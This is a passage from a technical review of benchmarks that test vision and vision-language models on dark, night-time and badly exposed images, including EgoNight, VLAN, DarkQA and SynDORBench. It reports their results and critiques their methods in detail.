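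Baek and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 further on ordinary ImageNet pictures, then repeated the training with half of those pictures replaced by ImageNet-ES photographs from outside the test set. Accuracy on the test photographs rose from 49.6% to 55.8%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures hardly changed. Strong digital alterations of the training pictures raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.0% to 57.4% but did not help on ImageNet-ES. So unfamiliarity with real exposure changes caused at least some of the errors, though the model may partly have learned the look of this particular screen and camera.

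The low scores with automatic exposure seem to contradict SNAP, where models did best near the camera's automatic exposure. The glowing screen may be responsible, because a bright rectangle in a dark room can skew a camera's light meter reading. A successor dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, supports this explanation. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, built it by photographing subjects that do not give off light, under six lighting arrangements. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 models in percent.

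| Camera settings | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| Average of the manual settings | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| Manual setting that makes the model most confident | 85.6 | 59.8 |

Without the glowing screen, automatic exposure beat the average manual setting. The last row comes from a method that takes several photographs of a scene and keeps the one for which the model gives its answer the highest probability. The model and the scene stay the same, so the large gain comes entirely from choosing a better picture. Some of the chosen pictures looked too dark or too bright for people to make out details. Both datasets are still used, for example in *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), which tests ways of adapting vision-language models to camera settings.

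ImageNet-ES has 200 classes and SNAP has ten, but ImageNet-ES consists of photographs of pictures on a screen, which can't show how light falls on a solid object. Web-trained models may also have learned from the original pictures, as with LAION-C, whereas Kotseruba and Tsotsos arranged and photographed SNAP's scenes for the test.

### A badly exposed picture is not a night scene

Kotseruba and Tsotsos used one camera, and they acknowledge that phones and webcams would be more relevant in practice. They had time for only two light levels. Their objects were inanimate and stood against a plain background, so a 30-second exposure came out sharp. The same exposure would blur a pedestrian walking down a street at night.

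The light differs too. SNAP's panels lit the table from both sides, and the researchers set the camera's colour balance by hand for each light level. SNAP has no street lamps or headlights, which can be over-exposed in a picture that is otherwise too dark. *HDR4CV* (Hanji, Alam and colleagues, 2021) provides a test set with low light, glare, and scenes with both very bright and very dark areas.

A dark picture in SNAP may also show a brightly lit table that the camera under-exposed. The published results combine the two light levels at each EV offset, so they don't show whether dim light lowers accuracy when the exposure is right. Researchers could test this with the dataset, because it includes the camera settings for every picture and covers the same scenes at both light levels.

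## Filming the same route by day and by night: EgoNight

*EgoNight* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on night video from cameras worn by people walking. SNAP's objects stood still on a table between two lamps, whereas a person wearing a camera at night walks past headlights and lit windows, turns their head and enters dark rooms. The set has 90 night videos, 70 of which are paired with a daytime video of the same route. The models must answer questions such as where the wearer put the keys or how much the milk cost.

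### Three sources of video

Fifty of the pairs are computer-generated. The program Infinigen generated indoor scenes, and people corrected the parts that looked unreasonable. They then moved a virtual camera through each scene at walking speed, and the graphics program Blender rendered the same path with day and night lighting. At night, 30 of the scenes have household lamps and 20 have a spotlight that imitates a torch. Unlike DarkQA, which dims finished pictures, this method recalculates where the light falls.

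The day and night versions differ in more than lighting, although Zhang and colleagues describe lighting as the only difference. According to their instructions, they also changed the background image that surrounds each scene, and the harder night videos have extra noise and motion blur. A new background could change the right answer to a question about the view from a window.

Another 20 pairs are real recordings from Sofia, Bulgaria. A person with a camera on their forehead first filmed a route by day. At night, the same person filmed it again while playing the day video on a phone, trying to match its pace, viewpoints and actions. The researchers then trimmed both videos to improve the match. Each pair took two to three hours to produce. The method is less precise than DarkDriving's self-driving car, which repeated its path to within centimetres, but it works in flats, shops and offices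 as well as on streets. It also captures actions such as locking a door or drinking water.

The last 20 videos are night clips from Oxford with no matching daytime videos. They come from Oxford Day-and-Night, a dataset that Wang, Bian and colleagues presented in *Seeing in the Dark* for research on 3D mapping. People wearing camera glasses recorded more than 30 km of walks at five places in the city, and software located the day and night recordings on a shared 3D map. The walkers did not repeat their paths, so the videos don't match frame by frame. Zhang and colleagues used only the night clips, though the map could help researchers find daytime views of the buildings in them.

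### Taking answers from the day video

EgoNight has 3,658 questions: 2,029 about the rendered videos, 813 about Sofia and 816 about Oxford. Of the 12 question types, eight use the same question and answer for both videos in a pair, including naming objects, reading text and giving directions. The other four apply only to the night videos and cover light sources, changes in the light, and moving people or vehicles. It is sensible to keep moving things out of the shared questions, since the same people and vehicles may not appear in both videos.

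Zhang and colleagues drafted the questions with GPT-4.1, a vision-language model from OpenAI, in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 described the night clip, with attention to one type of question, such as text or objects.
2. It wrote questions from the description and the night clip.
3. It answered the shared questions from the matching day clip, where more is visible. For Oxford and for the night-only questions, it answered from the night clip.

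People then watched both videos and deleted, corrected or added questions. They spent about two hours on each video, or roughly 200 hours in total. GPT-4.1 wrote about 40% of the final answers, which people checked and left unchanged, and people changed or wrote the rest.

GPT-4.1 was instructed to draft questions that would be harder to answer in low light, which probably makes the gap between day and night larger than it would be for ordinary questions. But it drafted them from the night clip, so it was unlikely to produce a question about something it failed to detect there, such as a cup in a dark corner. This makes the gap smaller. Annotators could add such questions by hand, but it is unclear which effect is stronger.

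### Scores at night

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models. The table gives percentage accuracy on the night videos for the two closed models and three of the models that anyone can download.

| Model | Rendered | Sofia | Oxford | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.8 | 31.1 | 39.0 | 30.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.3 | 32.7 | 34.8 | 30.60 |
| InternVL3-8B | 19.0 | 22.6 | 20.6 | 20.06 |
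| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 17.2 | 21.0 | 22.1 | 18.99 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 6.9 | 12.7 | 2.9 | 7.28 |

GPT-4.1 answered only about 12 more of the 3,658 questions correctly than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is too small a lead to rank them. Both models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

On the questions asked about both the day and night videos, accuracy fell at night by 32.8% on the rendered videos and by 25.0% on the Sofia videos. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether these are relative falls or percentage points, and they show the daytime scores only in a chart. The ten models average about 17% on the rendered night videos, so their daytime average would be about 26% if the fall is relative and 50% if it is in points. For Sofia, where the night average is about 19%, the daytime average would be 25% or 44%. The relative reading seems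 more plausible for a group that includes several small models, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm it.

Two other tests in EgoNight have clearer daytime scores, and neither uses questions that GPT-4.1 drafted. In one, a model receives a ten-second clip and must pick the clip of the same place from ten candidates taken from daytime videos. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. DINOv2 and Perception Encoder are image networks that compare clips by their visual features.

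| Model | Rendered, day clip | Rendered, night clip | Sofia, day clip | Sofia, night clip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6 | 54.1 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| Perception Encoder | 65.4 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 80.9 |
| DINOv2 | 45.7 | 28.7 | 84.5 | 74.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.4 | 27.7 | 73.9 | 56.3 |

Every model did worse with night clips. Some of the drop may come from having to match a dark clip with a bright one, which is harder than matching two clips in similar light, even when both clips are easy to see.

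In the other test, programs estimate the distance to each visible surface in the rendered videos, for which Blender supplies the true distances. The average error of the best program, UniK3D, rose from 22.4% of the true distance by day to 25.3% at night. For another program, Depth Anything, it rose only from 29.7% to 30.2%. So the effect of night depends heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy fell more at night on questions about objects and text than on questions about directions or counting, although models scored lower on directions and counting by day and so had less accuracy to lose.

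### Darkness, noise and blur

Zhang and colleagues divided the rendered night videos into three levels. The easy videos are moderately dark, the medium ones are very dark and noisy, and the hard ones add motion blur. Average accuracy was 18.5% on the easy videos, 15.9% on the medium ones and 13.0% on the hard ones. They conclude that darkness and noise together cause the largest drop, but by these figures accuracy fell 2.6 points from easy to medium and 2.9 points from medium to hard, where blur was added.

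Neither figure isolates the effect it is meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues write that they kept the scenes and questions fixed while changing the light, noise and blur. Yet the models' scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers if there are 1,430 easy, 387 medium and 212 hard questions, which add up to exactly 2,029. For example, the lowest hard score is 1.89%, or 4 out of 212. The three levels must therefore contain different questions, and scores on the hard set could be lower partly because its questions would be harder in any light.

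### GPT-4.1 as author, test-taker and judge

EgoNight tested GPT-4.1 but also used it to draft the questions and to judge whether each model's answer matched the correct one. This could favour GPT-4.1 if it is more likely to accept answers phrased like its own, or if its mistakes about a video ended up in the answer key.

Zhang and colleagues checked the judging in two ways. They asked people to review 300 of the decisions, and the people agreed with 287 of them (95.67%). They also tested whether GPT-4.1 did better when the official answer was in its own words. It did not, scoring 26.73% where people had left its answer unchanged and 27.87% where they had changed the answer or written it themselves.

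The second check's figures don't match GPT-4.1's overall accuracy. If the two groups together made up the whole test, that accuracy would be between 26.73% and 27.87%, but it is 30.93%. The check must therefore have used only some of the questions or a separate run of the model. The questions whose answers people left alone may also be of different kinds from those whose answers they corrected. A better check would compare GPT-4.1's lead over Gemini on the two groups, since any difference in difficulty between the groups would apply to both models.

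The Oxford scores are the most open to this kind of bias. GPT-4.1 drafted those answers from the same night clips it was later tested on, so any mistake the annotators missed could count in its favour. Gemini scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on the rendered and Sofia videos, but GPT-4.1 was 4.1 points ahead on Oxford, which gave it the overall lead. This pattern is consistent with an advantage from drafting the answers, but the Oxford lead is only about 34 questions, so it could also be due to chance or to a real strength on outdoor scenes.

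GPT-4.1's high score on Oxford is also surprising because Zhang and colleagues consider the lighting in those videos the most challenging. They suggest that people and models write easier questions when they have no day video to consult. Another explanation is that every Oxford answer was based on something GPT-4.1 or an annotator could see at night, whereas some answers for Rendered and Sofia may be visible only by day.

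### Answers missing from the night video

One question about a shop in Sofia asks how much the milk costs. The price on the tag is 4.20 lev, and a model read it correctly in the day video. Given the night video, it replied that it could not infer the price because of the dark. Zhang and colleagues describe the tag as unreadable at night, yet they tell the judge to mark such a reply wrong unless the official answer also says that the question can't be answered. They also tell the models to answer in every case, so a model can score on this question only by guessing the price.

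The annotators were supposed to prevent this by making sure that each shared question applied to both videos. But people who have just watched the day video know where the doors are, and may notice a faint outline at night that they would otherwise have missed. In another published example, the official answer is five doors, although two are nearly invisible under strong red light.

Dark Zurich and ACDC were also labelled with the help of daytime pictures, but they include a record of which parts annotators could identify from the night picture alone. Zhang and colleagues describe no such record for EgoNight. They did have four more people write answers for 20 of the videos without GPT-4.1's drafts, and the average similarity of those answers was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that people broadly agree, but not that they could find the answers in the night video. Two sentences that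 differ only in the number of doors may also count as very similar.

Without such a record, we can't tell how much of the fall in accuracy from day to night comes from gaps in the models' training and how much from information missing from the night videos. Pairing the day and night videos only rules out a change of scene as the main cause. Researchers could have new viewers answer every question from the night video alone, then report the models' scores separately for the questions that most viewers got right. Models might still be able to answer some of the other questions, since models in SNAP could read pictures that looked black to people.

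### What fine-tuning changed

Zhang and colleagues also trained one of the downloadable models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 70% of EgoNight and tested it on the rest, which shared no videos with the training set. A vision-language model has an image encoder, which turns pictures into lists of numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to write an answer. The researchers trained the image encoder alone, the language model alone, and then both together. The table gives percent accuracy on the held-out night videos, and its last two columns cover two of the question types.

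| Part trained | Rendered videos | Real videos | Naming objects | Giving directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.2 | 16.4 | 8.4 | 17.9 |
| Image encoder | 29.7 | 20.9 | 34.7 | 19.5 |
| Language model | 35.5 | 22.3 | 35.9 | 19.9 |
| Both | 36.3 | 25.6 | Not given | Not given |

Training raised accuracy on the same test videos, so some of the errors clearly came from a lack of suitable training. It is less clear that the model lacked training on night video in particular. Training the language model alone helped more than training the image encoder alone, even for naming objects, so the unchanged encoder must already have been passing on useful information about the dark scenes that the language model had not been using.

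Zhang and colleagues suggest that the language model learned to work with uncertain visual information. It could also have learned what kind of answer to give, how much detail the judge requires, or which objects are common in the rendered rooms, all of which would help on daytime videos too. The researchers could check this by training the same model on the day videos of each pair and testing it on the night ones. If it improved just as much, training on night videos would explain little of the gain. They don't report this test or any daytime scores after the training.

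Before any extra training, the model scored 23.2% on the held-out rendered videos but only 13.3% on the full set of rendered videos. The held-out questions may be easier, or the scoring may have differed. The rows of the table can be compared with one another, but not with the earlier results.

In a further experiment, the model was trained only on rendered videos and tested only on real ones. Accuracy rose from 14.8% to 20.6%, so training on rendered video helped with real night video. The gain can't have come from familiarity with particular streets or rooms, but it may have come partly from familiarity with the style of the questions, which was the same in training and testing.

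Rendered videos could conveniently replace real ones if they ranked models the same way. Zhang and colleagues report that the ten models' scores on the rendered videos have a correlation of 0.94 with their scores on the Sofia videos and 0.86 with their scores on the Oxford videos, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Recalculating from the overall scores they list for each source gives 0.90 and 0.97 instead.

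The two closed models score far higher than the other eight on all three sources, which raises the correlation. Without them, the correlation is only about 0.6 for Sofia but still about 0.9 for Oxford. The rendered videos can therefore distinguish strong models from weak ones, but they are less reliable for choosing between models of similar strength.

### Similar scores by day and night in VLAN

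In *VLAN*, a newer study with very different results, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models can guide five kinds of user past obstacles: two types of walking robot, a drone, a wheelchair user and a person who is blind or visually impaired. They turned videos of real places into 3D scenes, then used Unity, a program for making video games, to add obstacles such as traffic cones and plan new routes. The full dataset has 1,000 scenes: 474 by day, 251 at night, 131 at dusk and 144 with poor visibility. The test uses 100 of them, with 1,931 routes.

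For the drone and the four-legged robot, a model has to predict the next movements. For the other users, it writes directions. If a is the average success rate for directions and b is the average success rate for movements, the overall score is

2ab / (a + b)

This average, the harmonic mean, is low if either rate is low. A model with rates of 60% and 20% would score 30%, not the 40% a simple average would give. The table gives the overall scores in percent.

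| Model | Day | Night | Dusk | Poor visibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 15.9 | 14.8 | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.5 | 34.7 | 29.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0 | 42.3 | 32.7 | 39.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 43.3 | 42.0 | 36.8 | 41.2 |
| Idefics3-8B | 26.0 | 27.2 | 23.3 | 23.2 |
| Molmo2-8B | 27.5 | 21.7 | 19.5 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 19.0 | 20.9 | 12.7 | 19.5 |
| Average | 29.2 | 29.1 | 22.8 | 26.2 |

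Four of the seven models did better at night than by day, and the day and night averages are almost identical. All seven did worse at dusk than at night, although dusk is brighter. Darkness alone can't explain these results, so the dusk scenes probably differ from the night scenes in some other way.

They could easily do so, because these scores compare different scenes. In an invented example, a model succeeds on 40% of wide paths and 20% of narrow ones by day, and night lowers each rate by 10 points. If 30% of the daytime scenes and 80% of the night scenes have wide paths, the overall rates are

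day: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20% = 26%

night: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

The model does worse at night on every kind of path, but its overall scores for day and night are equal because the two sets contain different mixes of paths. Other mixes could make night look better than day, or much worse. In a paired set, both conditions have the same mix, so the 10-point loss would appear in the overall scores.

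The test also includes few night and dusk scenes. If its 100 scenes have the same mix of lighting as the full dataset, about 25 show night and 13 show dusk. Each scene has around 20 routes, but a model that misreads a scene may fail on many of them, so 20 routes in one scene are less informative than 20 routes in different scenes. Hu and colleagues ran each model once and give no margins of error. They mention that the same reconstructed place can appear under several conditions, so it may be possible to use their data to compare the same places by day and by night.

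VLAN may also require less vision from a model than EgoNight does. The instructions that accompany the pictures give the direction and distance of the goal and the obstacle. For the drone and the four-legged robot, they also specify which side to pass on. A model could use this information to plan a safe route without seeing the cone. If models rely on it, darkness would have little effect on the score.

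Another of VLAN's results fits this explanation. Hu and colleagues checked whether each model named the obstacle correctly in its written directions and whether its predicted movements succeeded. All seven models misnamed the obstacle on most of the routes where they succeeded. Idefics3-8B, for example, succeeded with the wrong name on 40.4% of routes and with the right name on 14.9%. This suggests that many successes did not depend on recognising what was in the way, although a model that gave the wrong name might have seen the obstacle and mistaken one kind of barrier for another.

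The inserted obstacles might also be easier to see than real ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the obstacles look less realistic than the scenes around them. For example, a traffic cone would stand out at night if it were lit more brightly than the street behind it.

These features limit how far VLAN contradicts EgoNight. VLAN's results are good evidence that vision-language models can complete some navigation tasks in night scenes when given the positions of the goal and the obstacle, but weak evidence that darkness does no harm. EgoNight's retrieval test is more convincing about the effect of darkness because it uses the same routes by day and at night.

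### Closed models and their training data

Zhang and colleagues write that researchers have developed and tested nearly all existing vision-language models in well-lit daytime conditions. They support the claim about testing by reviewing ten earlier question sets for video from wearable cameras, of which they class nine as daytime and one as mostly daytime. They give no count of training images to support the claim about development. Outside researchers can't make one for GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because OpenAI and Google have not released the images used to train them. The same may be true of the downloadable models, since a model's files do not include its training images.

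The Sofia and rendered videos are almost certainly free of sample contamination, because the first version of the EgoNight paper appeared in October 2025, after both closed models had come out. This is slightly less certain for the Oxford clips, which came from an existing dataset.

EgoNight does not rule out domain contamination, since the web has other videos of people walking through lit streets at night, and tourists photograph Oxford's old buildings after dark. Models trained after EgoNight's release may also have learned from its test videos and their answers.

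It is hard to tell from the closed models' scores how much night footage they were trained on. Wrong answers to about 70% of the questions could be due to a lack of night training, unreadable videos or questions that are hard even in daylight. Zhang and colleagues report the drop from day to night only as an average across models, so GPT-4.1's drop on the questions is unknown. Its retrieval score dropped by 21.5 points on the rendered videos and by 8 points on the Sofia ones, but those drops could have any of the same causes.

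Correct answers don't prove that a model learned from images of night streets either. On the Sofia videos, GPT-4.1 answered 38% of the questions about light sources correctly and Gemini 43%, which suggests that both have learned something about how lamps and torches look in the dark. But they could have learned it from pictures of dim rooms or stage lighting.

Developers could supply better evidence of whether their training data included night images. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. If a summary listed BDD100K, a driving dataset with many night images, it would show that the training data included some. A list of websites would make night images likely but would not show how many there were. A summary that did not mention night would not prove that night images were absent, because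 almost any large collection of photographs can include them.

Researchers can also try to infer from a model's responses whether a particular image was in its training data, a method called *membership inference*. A reliable positive result for one night photograph would show that the training data included night images. A negative result would rule out only that photograph, so even with a perfect test, researchers would have to check every night photograph the developer might have used to show that the data contained none.

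Tests with errors are harder to interpret. Suppose a test wrongly flags 5% of the images that a model has never seen. It would flag about 50 of 1,000 night photographs even if none were in the training data. A researcher would have to show that it flags old night photographs more often than ones taken after the model was trained. Even then, the difference might come from the cameras, because newer ones take cleaner photographs in the dark.

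To answer the question without releasing any images, OpenAI and Google could have people inspect a random sample of the training images and publish how many show night scenes.

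## Simulating darkness from well-lit images: DarkQA

Each real pair of videos in EgoNight took two to three hours to produce. A program can darken a well-lit picture in a moment, and the two versions then line up pixel for pixel. *DarkEQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) darkens views of indoor scenes this way to test how much vision-language models still recognise as the light fades. The test set has since been renamed DarkQA.

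### Pictures and questions

The pictures come from 52 scenes in HM3D-Sem, a collection of 3D models of indoor spaces with a label for every object. A person steered a virtual camera through each scene, and a program saved views at regular intervals. This produced 3,911 pictures, which are paired with about 9,400 questions. The questions cover what kind of room a picture shows, what the room is suitable for, whether it contains a certain object, what colour an object is, and which object is closest.

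The 3D models record what each pixel shows and how far away it is, so a program could work out the answers by fixed rules. For example, it includes a question about the closest object only if the picture shows at least two objects and one is clearly the closest. People then checked the results. The vision models choose from a short list of answers, and only an exact match counts as correct.

This avoids a weakness of EgoNight, where GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, was one of the models tested, and judged the answers. Park and colleagues add that it prevents data contamination, which is only partly true. The questions are new, but the scenes were already public, so a model may have been trained on pictures of the same rooms.

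### Dimming the light and dividing pixel values

DarkQA has five levels of darkness, L1 to L5, and L0 is the original picture. The simplest way to make a darker picture would be to divide every pixel value in the finished file by the same number. That gives the wrong result, because a JPEG or similar file does not store values in proportion to light. It uses a curved scale that leaves more room for dark tones. Park and colleagues approximate the curve with a power of 2.2. If s is a stored value as a share of the maximum, the amount of light is s^2.2, and the new stored value after dimming by ΔEV stops (each stop halves the light) is

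s′ = (2^(−ΔEV) × s^2.2)^(1/2.2)

Suppose a cup has a stored value of 200 and the table behind it 100, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The cup sends the camera about 4.6 times as much light as the table, not twice as much. If the light falls to a quarter, the formula gives 107 for the cup and 53 for the table. Dividing the stored values by four instead would give 50 and 25, which correspond to about 1/21 of the original light.

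The formula also shows how dark each level is. The last column gives the new value of a pixel that was pure white in the original.

| Level | Stops | Light remaining | White becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 2 | 1/4 | 136 |
| L2 | 4 | 1/16 | 72 |
| L3 | 6 | 1/64 | 39 |
| L4 | 7.5 | 1/181 | 24 |
| L5 | 9 | 1/512 | 15 |

Even with the right curve, this calculation leaves out noise. Photons arrive at random times, so a pixel that collects N photons on average typically varies by about √N. In good light, a pixel showing the table might collect 10,000 photons and vary by 100, or 1%. With 1/512 of the light, it would collect about 20 and vary by about 4.4, or 23%. If the cup reflects 10% more light than the table, the difference between them falls from 1,000 photons to about 2, less than half the random variation in the dim pixel. Scaling down a finished picture reduces the brightness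 and the variation by the same factor, so the variation stays at 1%.

The camera's electronics add further noise that does not decrease as the light dims. An error equivalent to five photons is negligible in a signal of 10,000 photons but serious in a signal of 20.

### Adding noise to a clean picture

Park and colleagues made two versions of every darkened picture. One has only the dimming. For the other, they simulated the noise in four steps:

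1. They reversed the camera's usual processing to estimate the raw values that its sensor would have recorded.
2. They divided this signal by a random factor between 100 and 300, added the random variation of so few photons, and multiplied the result back up.
3. They added noise from the electronics, faint horizontal bands and rounding errors.
4. They converted the result back into an ordinary picture, dimmed it to the chosen level and rounded it to 256 values.

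Park and colleagues describe the noise as dependent on the level, but the second step divides the light by 100 to 300 at every level, and the dimming comes afterwards. If the steps work as described, the noise is as strong relative to the picture at L1 as at L5, apart from the final rounding. The division makes the photon noise 10 to 17 times as large relative to the signal. A real drop to a quarter of the light would only double it, and a drop to 1/512 would make it about 23 times as large. The simulation therefore exaggerates the noise at L1 and somewhat understates it at L5. A noisy L1 picture is more like a photograph of a very dark room that the camera has brightened almost to normal.

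### Accuracy at each level

The table gives percent accuracy on the pictures with both dimming and noise. Anyone can download all the models except GPT-4o. The number at the end of a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 70.8 | 70.5 | 66.9 | 64.4 | 59.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 75.7 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 65.0 | 56.6 | 41.3 |
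| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.6 | 57.4 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 46.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.1 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 | 55.3 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.9 | 68.5 | 66.4 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 31.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.8 | 66.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 | 46.1 | 31.8 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 74.8 | 69.0 | 68.0 | 63.3 | 55.4 | 37.7 |

Most of the models scored about the same in full light, but their scores differed widely at L5. On the same scenes, GPT-4o lost 15.5 points and Qwen3-VL-32B lost 42.4. Larger models did not always do better in the dark. Qwen3-VL-32B did much worse at L5 than the 8B model in the same series, while InternVL3.5-30B did better than the smaller model in its series. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

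Park and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the questions and answer choices without any pictures. It did better than some of the vision-language models at L5, so a nearly black picture can lead to worse answers than no picture. On questions about colour, the models did worse than text-only GPT-4 at both L4 and L5. Park and colleagues compare this with human sight, which loses colour in the dark because the eye then relies on cells that register only brightness. The simulated noise includes a random colour tint, which could explain part of the drop more simply.

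### What an enhancement program recovers

A picture that is merely dim can be brightened, so Park and colleagues also ran the darkened pictures through DarkIR, a program that brightens and cleans up low-light photographs. The table shows the average accuracy of the six downloadable models, which was 73.0% on the original pictures.

| Pictures | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
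| Dimmed | 72.7 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 62.7 | 47.8 |
| Dimmed, then enhanced | 70.9 | 71.7 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 68.9 |
| Dimmed with noise | 66.7 | 65.4 | 59.9 | 51.8 | 37.4 |
| Dimmed with noise, then enhanced | 62.0 | 57.4 | 53.9 | 58.7 | 61.5 |

Dimming alone barely lowered scores at L1 and L2 but reduced them by 25 points at L5. Noise lowered scores by a further 6 to 11 points at every level, which fits the simulation's use of the same noise throughout.

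On noisy pictures, enhancement lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points at L1 to L3 and raised it by 7 points at L4 and 24 at L5. Park and colleagues suspect that DarkIR works best at certain levels of darkness. They regard the uneven results as a reason not to rely on enhancement, but a robot can measure its picture's brightness and run DarkIR only when it helps. Based on these averages, using it only from L4 onward would keep accuracy at 58.7% or higher at every level. This rule might not work in other places or with other cameras. Enhancement lowered a street-labelling model's score on Dark Zurich but more than tripled a car detector's score on DarkDriving.

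The gain at L5 also helps to distinguish information lost in the dark from information the models failed to use. DarkIR had only the dark picture, so it could not recover an object that had left no trace there. Enhancement recovered about two thirds of the 36 points that the models lost at L5 with noise, and more than four fifths of the loss from dimming alone. Much of the evidence must therefore have survived in pictures that the models misread. Some of the gain may not reflect recovered evidence, because a model that does worse than blind guessing can improve just by ignoring the picture.

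These results don't explain why the models misread the dark pictures. Fine-tuning the same models on darkened pictures of other homes would show how much training can reduce the drop in performance.

### Simulating a person at midnight: SynDORBench

DarkQA starts from a picture that already contains daytime light. *SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the lighting before producing the picture, as EgoNight does for its rendered videos. Its outdoor scenes, built in Blender, each show one person in a desert, in an open field or on a ship wharf, in the morning, at noon, in the evening or at midnight. The virtual camera copies common security cameras and is placed 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres away.

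Yee and colleagues derived those distances from a standard for security cameras, which specifies how many pixels per metre a viewer needs for a given task. At 23 metres there are about 44 pixels per metre, so a person 1.7 metres tall is about 75 pixels high. At 5.4 metres the same person is nearly 320 pixels high.

To imitate night vision, Yee and colleagues ran the midnight pictures through a program that brightens them, evens out the colours, removes noise and strengthens local contrast. This image enhancement does not imitate the infrared lamps that many security cameras use to light a scene. The researchers describe no step that adds sensor noise to the midnight pictures, so these may be easier to brighten than real night pictures.

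The main question is whether a person is visible in the picture. In daylight the right answer is always yes, but in the dark a person can be there but not visible. Yee and colleagues had people label a sample of 2,000 pictures, then trained a program to label the rest. The program compares the person with the background in brightness, colour and edges, and its labels matched the human ones 90.5% of the time.

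The table gives accuracy by distance and macro-F1 averaged over the three distances, all in percent. Macro-F1 gives the "yes" and "no" classes equal weight, so a model can't get a high score by always giving the more common answer. YOLO11x is an object detector, and the others are vision-language models. "NV" means night vision.

| Model | Day, 5.4 m | Day, 23 m | Night, 5.4 m | Night, 23 m | Macro-F1, night | Macro-F1, NV |
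| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO11x | 95.1 | 53.5 | 62.8 | 47.0 | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0 | 73.8 | 69.3 | 60.3 | 58.1 | 68.4 |
| InternVL3-1B | 100.0 | 95.1 | 78.2 | 72.0 | 67.1 | 75.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 100.0 | 79.6 | 72.5 | 62.3 | 61.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 94.1 | 63.1 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 36.7 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.9 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 75.7 | 70.7 | 67.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 52.4 | 53.1 |
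| Gemma 3n E2B | 100.0 | 98.8 | 75.1 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 77.5 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100.0 | 99.1 | 76.5 | 81.7 | 70.8 | 73.9 |

Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's downloadable models, has the highest accuracy, but its macro-F1 of about 52 means that it answered yes for almost every picture. Always answering yes also guarantees a perfect score by day. The accuracy of the two Gemma 3n models rises with distance at night, probably because "no" is the right answer for more of the distant pictures. At 23 metres, the scores of SmolVLM2-500M, a very small model, match those of a model that always answers no, which implies that "no" was right for a third of those pictures. Always answering yes would then be right 67% of the time, and 12 of the 18 models did worse.

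Night vision raised macro-F1 for 16 of the 18 models. As in DarkQA, the darker pictures must have held evidence that most models had not used.

Yee and colleagues report that smaller Gemma models tended to do better than larger ones. Their figures support this for night vision, where Gemma 3n E2B beat the larger E4B, but E4B did slightly better on the original night pictures. In all three kinds of light, InternVL3-1B beat InternVL3-8B, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Together with DarkQA's mixed results, this is fair evidence that size alone does not make a model reliable in the dark. It doesn't show that small size helps, because models in a series can also differ in design and training. For example, Gemma 3 4B has a different image encoder from the two Gemma 3n models.

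If a model finds a person whom human viewers would miss, SynDORBench marks it wrong, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know what machines can see. Some models in SNAP recognised objects in pictures that looked black to people. The program's labels also contain errors, and these matter most at short range, where few pictures have "no" as the right answer.

### What a simulated night leaves out

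DarkQA darkens every part of a picture by the same factor. A sunlit window therefore remains the brightest thing in the room, although at night it would be black and a lamp would be brightest. The method adds no new shadows, coloured lamplight on the furniture or headlights shining into the camera. The rooms also stay as they were by day, with no one asleep in the beds. DarkQA can measure how well a model reads an underexposed picture of a room, but a room at night looks different and is often harder to read. Blender can add lamps and recalculate the shadows, as EgoNight's rendered videos show, though SynDORBench has only one midnight setting.

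Simulation can also introduce artifacts. DarkQA's source pictures are computer renderings, so they may have flaws that no camera produces, and the program has to estimate the scene's brightness wherever the original is pure white. Because the noise comes from a few fixed formulas, a model trained on thousands of such pictures could learn to reverse them and score well on DarkQA without improving much on real photographs.

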